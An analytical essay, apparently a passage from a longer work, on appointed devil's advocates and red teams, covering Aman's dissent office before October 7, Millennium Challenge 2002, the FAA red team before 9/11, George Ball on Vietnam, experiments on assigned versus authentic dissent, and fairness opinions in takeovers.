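The former officers say part of the problem is that people get used to warnings. Other participants in Aman's debates often attacked the office's papers for resting on hypotheses. According to the INSS review, the office's founding idea was "to shock, upset, shake, and destabilize", which strained its relations with researchers, who could come to see its staff as troublesome and not thorough enough. Sternberg and his colleagues report that heads of intelligence research bodies were among those who doubted the office's value.

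Reserving the ipcha label for a few papers a year partly solved the problem, since an office that rarely objects is harder to dismiss. But readers could not tell from the label whether the office believed what it had written. In his Lebanon paper, Even argued for what he believed, but in its Egypt paper the office argued against the succession it thought most likely.

Aman's analysts could publish sincere disagreement as "personal opinion" papers, but they rarely did so in the Lebanon debate. No analyst published one before the withdrawal, apart from papers Kashi had written in earlier jobs and an ipcha paper that a section of the research division wrote for itself in 2000.

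### What the office warned of in September 2023

Before October 7, Israeli commanders thought Hamas was deterred. In September 2022 Aharon Haliva, the head of Aman, publicly predicted at least five more years of quiet in Gaza. Late that year Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, said Hamas was not even considering a response to Israeli strikes. According to the army's inquiry, published in February 2025 and cited by Bar-Joseph, Aman judged that Hamas was neither interested in a broad war nor preparing for one. Aman had obtained two versions of Hamas's plan for a large-scale attack, one in 2018 and the other in 2022. Israelis called the plan Jericho Wall, but the army did not treat it as a scenario to prepare for.

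As in 1973, the commanders also assumed they would find out in time if they were wrong. This time they relied largely on a very expensive set of technical projects that gave them access to Hamas's secrets, known in the press as "the secret tool". Bar-Joseph adds a political assumption. In his view, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to keep Hamas in power in Gaza as a counterweight to the Palestinian Authority in the West Bank.

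The same commanders were worried about war in general, but their warnings did not change the estimate for Gaza. Between March and July 2023 Aman sent Netanyahu four letters warning that the domestic conflict over his judicial reforms was weakening Israel's deterrence. In mid-July Ronen Bar, who led the Shin Bet security service, gave Netanyahu what he called "a strategic warning of war". Herzi Halevi, the new chief of staff, warned that an attack had become more likely.

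The devil's advocate did dispute that estimate, four times within a week. The dates come from The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which summarises a Channel 12 television report:

- On September 21 the head of the office sent a note that went to decision-makers across the army and the government.
- On September 26 he sent a second note to the same readers and made the argument in a speech at Aman's annual strategic assessment session.
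- On September 27 he repeated it at a weekly debate before the head of Aman.

He argued that Hamas would "soon launch a confrontation with Israel" because events were turning against the group. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery.

This account relies on a letter the officer wrote on December 3, eight weeks after the attack, and hindsight may have made him remember his arguments as clearer than they were. But he gave exact dates and named a wide readership, so many people could contradict him.

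As the officer described it, the warning was about a confrontation but did not specify its form. He did not mention a ground invasion, a mass abduction, the border towns or a date. Israel's most recent war with Hamas, in May 2021, had been fought mainly with rockets and air strikes. A commander could have accepted the whole argument and prepared for another war like that one.

Even so, the officer had named the right enemy and the right period, which the July warnings had not. He had also directly challenged the central assumption about Hamas. But he does not seem to have questioned the belief that Israel would see an attack coming, and that belief made it much easier for commanders to accept the risk of being wrong about Hamas's intentions.

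### The analysts and observers who meant it

Soldiers much lower in the hierarchy had more specific information. In late September or early October, a sergeant in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, wrote to the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and other senior officers. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research centre, quotes the sergeant, identified only as "V", as writing that Hamas's plan was "no longer a plan only on paper" and that the time had come to warn the nation. A lieutenant colonel in intelligence replied to V's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

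Lawfare cites Israeli press reports that Unit 8200 learned weeks before the attack that Hamas was training to invade Israel and take up to 250 hostages, very close to the number it actually took. The unit failed to get the warning across to the officials who needed it.

The soldiers who watched the Gaza fence on screens, most of them young women, saw Hamas training faster, driving convoys of pickup trucks near the border and studying Israel's surveillance equipment. One said afterwards that everyone could tell something was about to happen. Witnesses disagree about where the soldiers' reports got lost. Some say intelligence officers in the Gaza Division belittled the reports. Others say the division received them, but they disappeared on the way to more senior commanders.

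V and the observers were authentic dissenters with direct knowledge of what they described. V's superiors could not have attributed the warning to role-playing, but they rejected it anyway. Rank may have mattered more than sincerity, although a colonel who had four opportunities to speak did no better.

### The last night

In the hours before the attack, Hamas members switched on Israeli SIM cards that the Shin Bet had secretly supplied. Hayman later compared this alarm to a red button that "screams war". Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officials found an explanation for each of the signs that night. Halevi and the heads of Southern Command and the Operations Directorate conducted most of the overnight assessments. Haliva knew of the signs but did not take part. The devil's advocate was on Haliva's staff, so even an excellent one would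 have had little chance to influence those assessments.

Israel Hayom (2026) published a new account of Halevi's part in them. He was told that every intelligence official agreed Hamas was in its normal routine and would do nothing unusual in the near future. Halevi wrote "Do not think this is nothing" at the top of a sheet of paper and tried to imagine what Hamas might be planning. He was trying to be his own devil's advocate, with very little time and against advice that was unanimous only because the people who disagreed were not among those giving it.

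### What investigators and intelligence veterans concluded

Israel's first official answers came from the army's February 2025 inquiry into itself, which found that reliance on the secret tool had for years reduced the weight of other kinds of intelligence in its warnings. For example, Bar-Joseph writes that Aman had stopped running agents in Gaza more than a decade before the war and in 2021 disbanded the unit that followed public sources. He concludes that the mechanisms for control and doubt failed in 2023 as they had in 1973, and that politicians did not challenge the estimates either.

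State Comptroller Matanyahu Englman told a parliamentary committee in March 2025 that the army's inquiries "do not present the full picture" (Benson, 2025, *Israeli Army Probes of October 7 'Don't Present Full Picture'*). The army had a conflict of interest in investigating its own failure, but its findings about Aman's methods are still useful because they are mostly admissions.

The army's publishing house has since released a book of essays on the failure, in which intelligence veterans propose different remedies. Yossi Kuperwasser's *The "Perfect Storm"* argues that Israel had enough information but misjudged its meaning. He wants Aman to rethink how it assembles research teams, trains analysts and checks their work. Yoni Hertz's *On Surprise, Framing and Intelligence Research* is harsher about the devil's advocate office, calling it an artificial mechanism that cannot challenge how analysts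 frame a question. He wants analysts to consider the full range of an adversary's possible actions in every study and regularly test their forecasts against events.

Ofer Shelah, in *The Question Is Not How the Room Looks but How People Talk in It*, doubts that any reorganisation would be enough, because rigid hierarchy, conformity and hidden politics would survive it. The Agranat reforms are good evidence for his view. Israel had built up several agencies so that they would check one another, but in 2023 the Shin Bet and Aman, which both watched Gaza under a poorly defined division of responsibility, held the same view of Hamas despite having different sources. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning*, asks more generally whether the country's security institutions are still fit for purpose.

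### A weak office, unreceptive leaders or an impossible task

The office may have failed because it was weak, but it had access. In one week its head put his argument to the government, the army's leaders and the head of Aman in person. Research was probably its more serious weakness. In 2003 Kashi had turned a guess about missiles into a finding by going through the files. The equivalent in 2023 would have been to look for evidence that Hamas was preparing for the confrontation the office expected, and Jericho Wall and the training reports were there to find. The officer's later summary gives only strategic reasons. A larger office might have connected those reasons to V's evidence, but it could also have missed that evidence, because it would have had much more material to search than Kashi had.

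Nobody could have worked out the date or form of the attack from Hamas's motives alone, so it would be unfair to blame the office for not forecasting October 7. But commanders did not need a forecast to take precautions. Suppose that strengthening the border for a month cost 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50 if Hamas attacked (both figures are invented). Extra troops would be worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack that month was above 1 in 50. At that threshold, no attack would come in 49 months out of 50. As the quiet May of 1973 had shown, a warning that comes to nothing can strengthen the belief it challenged, so a devil's advocate can reasonably ask for such precautions sometimes, but not every month.

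The remaining explanation is that leaders did not want to hear the warning. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that the worldviews and priorities of civilian leaders determine whether they challenge, discount or ignore warnings, and that psychological and organisational explanations miss this. Lebanon fits this argument well, since Barak welcomed papers that supported his plans. Netanyahu's reaction to the July warnings may fit too. But politics cannot fully explain Gaza, because an intelligence officer called V's warning imaginary, and army officers also discounted the danger there, including some who had told Netanyahu that war was becoming more likely.

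Unreceptive leadership is therefore the best-supported of the three explanations, if "leadership" includes the intelligence hierarchy as well as the cabinet. The office's warning seems to have been disregarded, since the army could still have reinforced the border in late September, but the warning was sound only as a general one.

The two kinds of dissent might have been more effective together. The colonel who headed the office had a motive and a rough date for an attack, and an audience, while V had the plan and evidence that Hamas was rehearsing it. With V's evidence, the colonel would have been much harder to dismiss as someone paid to disagree. Even so, he might not have been believed, since the navy's researchers already had the missile reports in 2003 and could not believe that Iran would do such a thing.

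## Millennium Challenge 2002: a war game whose opponent was restrained

In the summer of 2002, while Pentagon staff were challenging the CIA over Iraq and al-Qaeda, the US armed forces held their largest joint experiment yet. Millennium Challenge 2002 ran from July 24 to August 15 and cost $250 million. About 13,500 people took part, at nine sites with live troops and 17 with computer simulations. Joint Forces Command, a headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, that developed ways for the services to fight together, organised the game. The scenario was set in 2007 and tested whether American forces could by then defeat a determined enemy quickly, an approach the command called "rapid decisive operations".

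The command's hypothesis combined three ideas, which Grover Myers (2002), one of its analysts, explained in *Millennium Challenge 2002*. A "standing joint force headquarters" of 50 to 60 planners would work together permanently, so nobody would have to assemble a staff in a crisis. An "operational net assessment" would pool everything known about the enemy's politics, economy and forces, and link possible American actions to their likely effects. Commanders would use it for "effects-based operations", which combine diplomacy, information, economic pressure and force to change the enemy's behavior, with less emphasis on destroying its army.

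General William Kernan, who led the command, brought in Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, to play the enemy. Kernan later said he had chosen Van Riper for being controversial. Six days before the war game began, Kernan told reporters that it was "free play" and that the opposing force "has the ability to win here", according to an *Army Times* story excerpted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008).

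### The attack on the fleet

*Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), a secret report that Van Riper gave the command, is the fullest account of the enemy's side. The journalist Nate Jones requested it in 2013, and the Pentagon released a redacted version eleven years later, after reviews by five agencies, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

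Van Riper played a rogue general who controlled the south of a Gulf country called Red. The American side, Blue, had moved large forces into the Gulf and sent him a list of demands with a deadline of July 27. He tried twice to open talks, without success. Since Blue seemed certain to attack, he decided to strike first.

He knew that Blue could intercept his communications, so he sent sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with flashing lights. On July 26 he rehearsed the air attack over land with about two thirds of the planned aircraft, and Blue did not react. Early the next morning a second group of American amphibious ships came through the straits, and he attacked with missiles and aircraft. Nineteen ships, including the aircraft carrier, sank within ten minutes, according to Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. Some other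 accounts give the number as 16.

The umpires, known as the control group, ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that the umpires had reached this ruling by working backwards from the smallest fleet Blue needed to continue.

### Restrictions on Red

Some limits on Red predated the attack. The control group had let Blue's forces reach the Gulf unhindered, although Red had planned to lay mines and fire missiles from merchant ships along their route. Red could not start any significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. because the game had too few staff to run around the clock. Blue could also use weapons that did not yet exist. Its ships fired 67 more missile interceptors than the Navy would have owned in 2007, even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

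The control group became much more intrusive after the fleet was back in play:

- On July 29 it changed the night rules on land so that Blue could start fighting and Red could not.
- The same day its staff had Red switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and planned to turn off any that survived.
- Van Riper wanted to use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused.
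- On August 5 Blue could not muster enough force to attack four disputed islands, so the control group had Red's troops on two of them surrender.
- Blue could not find Red's commander, so from August 5 the control group scripted his location every day until his planned death on August 9.

Van Riper also lost control of his own side on July 29, when he found that his chief of staff, George Utter, had assembled the staff and was giving them different orders from his. Utter worked full-time for Joint Forces Command under Brigadier General Jim Smith, the exercise director, who had been sending him instructions directly. Van Riper told *Army Times* that he stepped down as commander so that Utter would not have to choose between him and Smith. He stayed on as an adviser, which may be why the command's spokesman said there was no record of his quitting.

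Van Riper was independent, but the man who carried out his orders was not, so the sponsor could control the opposing force without dismissing its commander.

### The organisers' reply

Kernan and Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, answered the complaints at a Pentagon briefing on September 17, transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Kernan conceded that "an awful lot" of what Van Riper said was valid from his perspective, and said he regretted using the words "free play". But he denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance.

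He argued mainly that the exercise had to keep to a fixed schedule. Congress had told the command to combine live forces with simulation. The services needed their ships and aircraft for real operations, including the war in Afghanistan, and the C-17 transports were available for only 36 hours. After a chemical attack in a real war, American commanders would have waited for the chemicals to disperse or landed somewhere else. In the exercise they could do neither, so Kernan's staff ruled the attack out.

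Restarting the game was also ordinary practice. General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that a force killed on the first day could either sit idle for the next 13 days or be revived and keep producing results. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), an anonymous critic's essay, includes his remark and accepts the restart. Micah Zenko accepts it too. He told Jones that the live exercises could not have gone ahead realistically without the fleet, but he also called Van Riper's specific criticisms "devastating".

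Finally, Kernan said that the simulation had made the attack easier. The real amphibious ships had to stay in fixed lanes near the coast to avoid commercial traffic, and the software moved the simulated fleet to the real ships' location, although the Navy would normally have fought from over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because they had started firing at civilian ships and aircraft.

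These serious flaws make the loss of 19 ships a poor forecast of a real battle. Van Riper's report addresses a related flaw, which is that Blue's missiles in the model could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare therefore recalculated the losses without any air-launched hits and found that Blue would have lost only one fewer ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. The recalculation did not correct for the fleet's position, so nobody knows how many ships would have survived farther out.

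Kernan's explanations, including the one about shipping lanes, do not account for the warning failure that Cash described. Cash said that he had seen the attack coming and that Blue's commander had sensed it too, but that the commander's staff "had absolutely no idea". The operational net assessment was supposed to warn the staff, and Cash said that "obviously, it failed".

The refusal to let Red use chemical weapons is harder to assess because the organisers gave several reasons for it. The exercise director told Van Riper that sarin did not fit the character he was playing, and Cash repeated this in September. When Red asked again on August 1, the control group said Blue's response would be too highly classified for the exercise. Kernan later cited the aircraft schedule. All three reasons may be true, but Van Riper maintained that the character he was given was plainly willing to use chemical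 weapons.

### What the exercise could validate

The restart was defensible, but that does not mean the experiment validated the command's ideas. According to the same critic's *X. Did MC 02 validate anything, or was Van Riper right?* (2006), the command's spokesman, Captain John Carman, announced that the experiment had validated all the major concepts.

From July 29, the control group adjusted events until Blue could proceed. Blue would therefore have won whether its concepts were good or bad, so its victory could not show which they were. Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge, who both served on a separate Pentagon red team that supported the exercise, write in War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* that the umpires restored the fleet several times, each time taking away some of Red's capabilities, until Blue could hold its own.

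Effects-based operations suffered most from this, because they are meant to change an enemy commander's mind, and after July 29 the enemy commander was no longer making the decisions. Even before then, he had seen almost no sign of Blue's diplomacy or propaganda. Control group staff later told him that Blue had produced plenty of propaganda, but for some reason nobody had passed it to Red.

At a review on August 1, Blue's commander presented a planned special operations raid as a sign that the net assessment worked. Van Riper wrote that the intelligence for the raid had really come from the control group, whose staff later "reversed-engineered" the raid to fit the assessment's database. In September, Cash told reporters that the assessment had persuaded the commander to use a small force in what appears to be the same raid.

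Some of the command's ideas could be tested without an enemy that was free to act. Kernan said that the standing headquarters had helped an Army corps, called in with less than two weeks' notice, to do in days what used to take weeks or months. A planning system costing about $500,000 let the commander stay in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders from an aircraft. A scripted opponent does little harm to tests of whether a staff can organise itself and communicate, but a game against one cannot show that the staff's plans would work.

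Kernan eventually put forward only two of the four main concepts, the standing headquarters and a group linking commanders with civilian agencies. He said that effects-based operations "ain't ready yet" and that the tools for the net assessment did not exist. That winter Myers wrote that American forces could not yet conduct rapid decisive operations on the scale desired. This was much more honest than Carman's announcement. But Myers also wrote that they could do so within the decade if the command's recommendations were carried out, and the scripted victory was no evidence for that.

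U.S. Joint Forces Command gave a more favourable account in its own final report, released about ten years later, calling the exercise "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". According to Jones, the 752-page report described the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful". Anderson and Dilegge complain that the umpires broke a promise to record the earlier runs in the analysis. Cash's remarks and the final report show that the command did not ignore the attack altogether, but it had let the people who developed the concepts run both the game and the analysis.

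Cash thought Van Riper had confused two jobs. An opposing force gives troops someone to fight and may have to follow a script, whereas a red team challenges an idea from the moment its author "puts pen to paper". The distinction is useful, and much of the scripting would have been acceptable in a training exercise. But Kernan had promised an enemy who could win, and the command then used the results to recommend what the armed forces should adopt.

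From July 29 onwards, the exercise no longer tested rapid decisive operations against a thinking enemy, because nothing Red did could alter the result. An organiser with 36 hours of aircraft time and a landing to complete would have had reason to script the enemy even if he sincerely wanted to know whether the concepts worked. Kernan said he would prefer to do much of this work in simulation, where a game can be stopped and run again. The stakes were higher than usual because Donald Rumsfeld asked Kernan what the exercise had taught that "we ought to apply to Iraq", which American forces invaded seven months later.

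### The aviation regulator's red team

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the opposite problem. Its red team could attack airport security much as a terrorist might, and it usually won. Congress had created the team, according to AviationPros' *Ex-Employee Says FAA Warned before 9/11*, and Bogdan Dzakovic was one of its leaders from 1995 to 2001. In his testimony, *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks*, Dzakovic (2003) said that the team had breached security up to 90% of the time.

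Some results were worse. Dzakovic recalled in *The Paul Revere Forum* that in 1996 the team put simulated bombs into checked baggage at a major European airport and got all 31 through. The Village Voice reported that the team succeeded in 446 of 450 attempts at San Francisco, and that the FAA's security chief ended the team's work at Frankfurt after it got through all 13 times. Dzakovic bypassed his supervisors and wrote to the FAA's administrator, Jane Garvey, warning of a possible "tidal wave" of terrorist attacks.

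The 9/11 Commission's staff found that aviation officials did little to tighten screening even in the months before the attacks, when intelligence agencies were close to panic about al-Qaeda, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Suicide Hijacking Idea Was Ignored*. Dzakovic told the commission that his superiors had suppressed the team's warnings and in some cases ordered it not to write up its findings. He was a whistleblower in dispute with his employer, so his account of his superiors' motives needs more support than his test results do.

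If he is right about the orders, the FAA was disregarding its red team's findings, not running tests for show. Officials who were sure that no finding could affect them would have had no reason to stop one from being written down. Joint Forces Command had stopped its red commander from producing more bad results, while the FAA let its team produce them and then failed to act. The FAA's failure is easier to prove because the team had counted its successes and the agency could have tightened screening at any time.

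Acting on the findings might not have stopped the hijackers. Many of the team's tests involved bombs, and the FAA was already more worried about explosives than about suicide hijackings. Before September 2001, screeners who found a small knife usually gave it back to the passenger.

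## Appointed devil's advocates in companies, and the experiments that tested them

Companies seldom stage war games against their own strategies. A common substitute is a devil's advocate, whom the chair appoints before a meeting approves a proposal.

The Roman Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587. The Berkeley psychologist Charlan Nemeth explains in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) that the advocate might claim, for example, that a prospective saint's miracles were fraudulent, while a "God's advocate" argued in favour of sainthood. This was one of several checks in a process that could take decades or centuries. The advocate therefore had time to investigate, and the Church never relied on the advocate alone, but both advantages are lost when a manager asks a colleague to play the part for half an hour.

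In 1983 Pope John Paul II streamlined the canonization process and removed the devil's advocate's duty to argue against candidates. When the Church later considered Mother Teresa, it heard from a sincere critic instead of an assigned one. It invited evidence from the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had publicly called her a fraud, and then decided that his argument was irrelevant.

Business scholars took up the idea of organised disagreement in 1969, when Richard Mason published a study of dialectical inquiry, in which a critic must also offer a rival plan. Two years later the psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term "groupthink" for the way close-knit groups suppress doubts. One of his remedies was to appoint a devil's advocate. The management scholar Aldag lists articles from 1972 to 1987 on groupthink and its remedies in periodicals for managers, lawyers and doctors.

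### George Ball and the domesticated dissenter

By then, Thomson (1968) had already published a well-known account of the role going wrong. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, he drew on his years as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House to explain why officials who doubted the war had so little effect on it. His main example was George Ball, the under secretary of state.

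Ball's opposition was sincere and early. In 1961 he warned President Kennedy that the United States would have 300,000 men in Vietnam within five years, and Kennedy told him he was crazy. By the end of 1966 there were about 385,000. In an oral history interview, *Under Secretary George Ball* (1971), he recalled finding no sympathy in 1963 for his view that the country ought to get out.

According to Thomson, Ball's colleagues responded to his doubts by encouraging him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. Each time they considered escalating the war, they asked him to speak. Ball could feel he had fought for what was right, the others could feel they had fully heard the case for restraint, and the escalation went ahead. Thomson called this "the domestication of dissenters". President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".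 Thomson admitted that he too had enjoyed being his employer's "favorite dove".

Dissenters had their own reasons to go along with this. Thomson described an "effectiveness" trap, in which officials stayed silent or gave way on one issue to keep their influence for the next. The administration also assigned doubters to public relations because they were good at calming other doubters. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations.

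On July 1, 1965, Ball warned Johnson in a memo (quoted by ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections) that nobody could assure him of beating the Viet Cong, no matter how many troops he sent. Before the end of the month, Johnson had approved a force of 44 battalions. When Ball left office the following year, Johnson joked about the press calling him the devil's advocate, saying he had never known the Devil to need one (*Remarks at a Farewell Ceremony Honoring Former Under Secretary of State*).

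Thomson had been on the losing side of these arguments, and he conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet. Ball also thought that domestic politics would have made it almost impossible for Johnson to withdraw immediately after Kennedy's death. The devil's advocate label was not the only reason Ball lost, but it let his colleagues treat his sincere objections as a role he was playing. Psychologists later tested whether that changes how people think.

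### What assigned criticism adds

Most of the early experiments compared ways of running a group and did not test whether it mattered if critics believed their own objections. Under consensus, members talk until they agree. Under devil's advocacy, half the group writes a plan and the other half criticises it until a revised version satisfies everyone. Under dialectical inquiry, the critics also write a counter-plan based on opposite assumptions, and the whole group debates both plans.

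David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) had groups of MBA students analyse a business case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus. The groups using either of the first two methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more inclined to accept their group's decision.

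The main result held up in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989), which studied fast-rising middle managers over repeated sessions. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again led to better decisions but lower acceptance than consensus, this time with no difference between the two methods. Practice improved the decisions, reduced the time they took and made members react more favourably.

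Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, offered an explanation by comparing each group's output with the average of what its members had produced alone. Groups that used either kind of organised conflict did significantly better than that average. Consensus groups did not, so there was no clear sign that they had gained anything by meeting.

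Researchers have never settled whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. In two business-game experiments, one with undergraduates and one with experienced managers, *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) found that dialectical inquiry left firms in a better long-term position and that participants were happier with it, unlike in earlier studies. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a messy planning problem and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). Fjermestad counted 52 studies since Mason's and found that the field and case studies supported dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favoured devil's advocacy (*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, 2019).

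Charles Schwenk combined the earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. This is a real benefit, but the standard of comparison was often so low that almost any competent second analysis should improve on it. In much of this research, including Schwenk's 1984 experiment, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, the alternative was an "expert" approach in which people receive one analysis from staff specialists and nobody criticises it.

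### Whether the critic has to mean it

Nemeth began her experiments at Berkeley in 1998 because she doubted that people could fake dissent. In her first study, four people sat at one table, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case by choosing one of eight ranges, the lowest being "$1 to $75,000" and the highest "over $525,000". Nemeth had picked a case in which everyone would start low, and every participant's initial figure was below $150,000.

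The other members' messages were preprogrammed. Some participants saw everyone agree with them, while others saw one member argue for a high award. The dissenter always made the same arguments, but in half of these cases participants believed they were the member's own opinion, and in the other half that the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an apparently sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the position they already held, which is worrying if the advocate is appointed to open people's minds.

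One possible explanation was that participants did not know what the advocate really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* by having groups discuss a management problem for eight rounds. In one set of groups, nobody knew the advocate's real opinion. In a second, everyone knew that the advocate privately agreed with the majority. In a third, the closest to Ball's situation, everyone knew that the advocate believed the assigned argument. A fourth set heard the same script from a dissenter whom nobody had asked to object.

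Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Those who had heard the unassigned dissenter produced more solutions and more creative ones. The three kinds of advocate did not differ on any measure, so even an advocate known to believe the position lost the advantage once the experimenter had assigned the role. If the same thing happens in government, Ball's colleagues weakened his case by assigning him the role of devil's advocate, even though they knew he believed what he argued.

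But the "authentic" dissenter was an accomplice typing from a script, so the experiment shows the effect of seeming sincere, not whether sincere people find better arguments or press them harder. Neither of these two studies measured whether the group reached the right answer, though having more ideas and weighing both sides should help with that.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, compared real disagreement with devil's advocacy. The researchers asked 201 employees and managers which of several alternatives they preferred, then formed groups of three who either all agreed or were split two to one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how much each group favoured information that supported its preferred option. A real minority reduced this bias more than an advocate did, partly because disagreement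 made groups less confident and so more inclined to look for evidence that they were wrong.

Real disagreement and an assigned critic may also work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) formed unanimous and split groups of three and had them divide money between two alternatives over several rounds, to see which groups would keep backing a losing choice. Split groups that also used a devil's advocate did this less. Perhaps the procedure guaranteed the minority a turn to speak, and the advocate could draw on the minority's real objections.

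### Reconciling the results

These findings are consistent because the experiments made different comparisons. Schweiger compared groups that had assigned critics with groups that had no organised criticism, and the groups with critics did better because someone had looked for flaws. Nemeth compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters who used exactly the same words, so neither had the advantage of extra analysis. A company whose directors all agree will probably do better with an assigned critic than with none, but better still with a director who really disagrees.

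Listeners also have a sensible reason to treat an appointed advocate differently from a colleague who objects unprompted. The advocate would have objected to any plan, so only the arguments count. Because the colleague could have stayed silent, listeners learn something from the objection even before they hear the reasons for it. Nemeth adds that nobody can persuade a person who is playing a role, so listeners have less reason to engage.

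The gap may be wider in an actual company, where the advocate has no script. *Creating contrarian teams*, Business Standard's extract from a book on group decisions, points out that an appointed advocate has little to gain by pressing hard and often doesn't. It recommends giving roles to experts who know different things, so that their disagreements are real.

That advice assumes the dissenters exist and will speak. If people are afraid to speak, an official format for objections can protect them, as it did for the Israeli major who suspected that Syria was building a reactor. A chair could begin by asking privately who has doubts, give those people time and data to prepare, and appoint an advocate only if nobody comes forward. The chair would be wise not to call the doubters devil's advocates.

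### What small groups cannot show about boards

Fjermestad notes that the groups in these experiments consisted mostly of students and that the experimenters left out leadership. That omission matters for a board, which judges proposals from a chief executive who may have helped choose its members. Warren Buffett, who ran the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, complained in his letter to shareholders for 2019 that directors sometimes earned $250,000 to $300,000 for about two weeks' work a year. According to Insurance Journal's *Buffett Warns of Corporate Directors Too Beholden to CEO* (2020), he thought such pay could make nominally independent directors reluctant to oppose a chief executive, especially over takeovers. He also wrote that CEOs seeking directors "don't look for pit bulls."

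An assigned critic may achieve less on a board than in an experiment. A student in a laboratory doesn't risk a quarter of a million dollars by objecting, and usually doesn't have to criticise a plan on which the boss has already spent months, using figures supplied by the boss's staff. But directors work together for years, which may help, since Schweiger's managers improved with practice.

The lower acceptance in the conflict groups, only a questionnaire score in an experiment, may also do more harm in a company, where executives who dislike a decision can carry it out badly. Amason's study of real top management teams, *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996), found in two samples that conflict had contradictory effects on the quality of decisions and on members' acceptance of them. De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of teams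 and found that more disagreement about the task went with worse performance. That is only a correlation, and teams in trouble probably argue more, but it is a reason not to assume that every boardroom quarrel improves the result.

### Fairness opinions and Buffett's second adviser

In a takeover, directors often pay an investment bank for a fairness opinion, a letter telling the board of the buyer or the seller that the price is financially fair to that company's shareholders. These letters became routine in the United States after 1985, when Delaware's supreme court ruled that the directors of Trans Union had breached their duty by approving its sale without finding out enough about its value. The letter helps directors show a court that they took advice.

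The bank that writes a fairness opinion is often already advising on the takeover. It typically receives one fee for the opinion, whatever the conclusion, and a much larger one if the deal closes. American rules require the bank to disclose a fee that depends on the deal closing if shareholders will see the opinion, but disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

A bank can favour a deal without writing anything false, because valuations are so sensitive to assumptions. One standard method values a company that produces cash $C$ next year, growing at a rate $g$ for ever, as

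$$V=\frac{C}{r-g}$$

where $r$ is the annual return that investors require. Suppose a company will produce $100 million. With a required return of 10% and growth of 2%, it is worth $1.25 billion. With a return of 8% and growth of 4%, it is worth $2.5 billion. All four percentages might be defensible, and a bank that reports the whole range can call almost any price within it fair.

Banks nearly always find the price fair, but this alone is weak evidence of bias. A bank that thinks a price is unfair will normally say so in private, and the parties can then renegotiate or give up before anyone publishes a letter. Buffett spoke from experience, having once run the investment bank Salomon Brothers. Fortune (2015) reported his complaint that bankers, "being paid as they are for action", urge their clients to pay premiums even when these destroy the reason for the deal. His testimony is informed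 and the incentive is plain, but a board cannot infer from either how often the advice is wrong.

In his letter for 2009, Buffett proposed that directors considering a takeover paid for in shares should hire a second adviser to argue against the deal, and pay that adviser only if the deal does not go through. Ten years later, in *Warren Buffett's 2019 Shareholder Letter*, he suggested a more even contest between one adviser for the deal and one against, with the winner paid perhaps ten times as much as the loser. The table uses invented fees to show how these arrangements would work.

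| Adviser | Fee if the deal goes ahead | Fee if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Bank that advises on the deal and writes the opinion | $10 million | $2 million |
| Second adviser, 2009 proposal | Nothing | $8 million |
| Adviser in favour, 2019 proposal | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Adviser against, 2019 proposal | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Reviewer on a flat fee | $1 million | $1 million |

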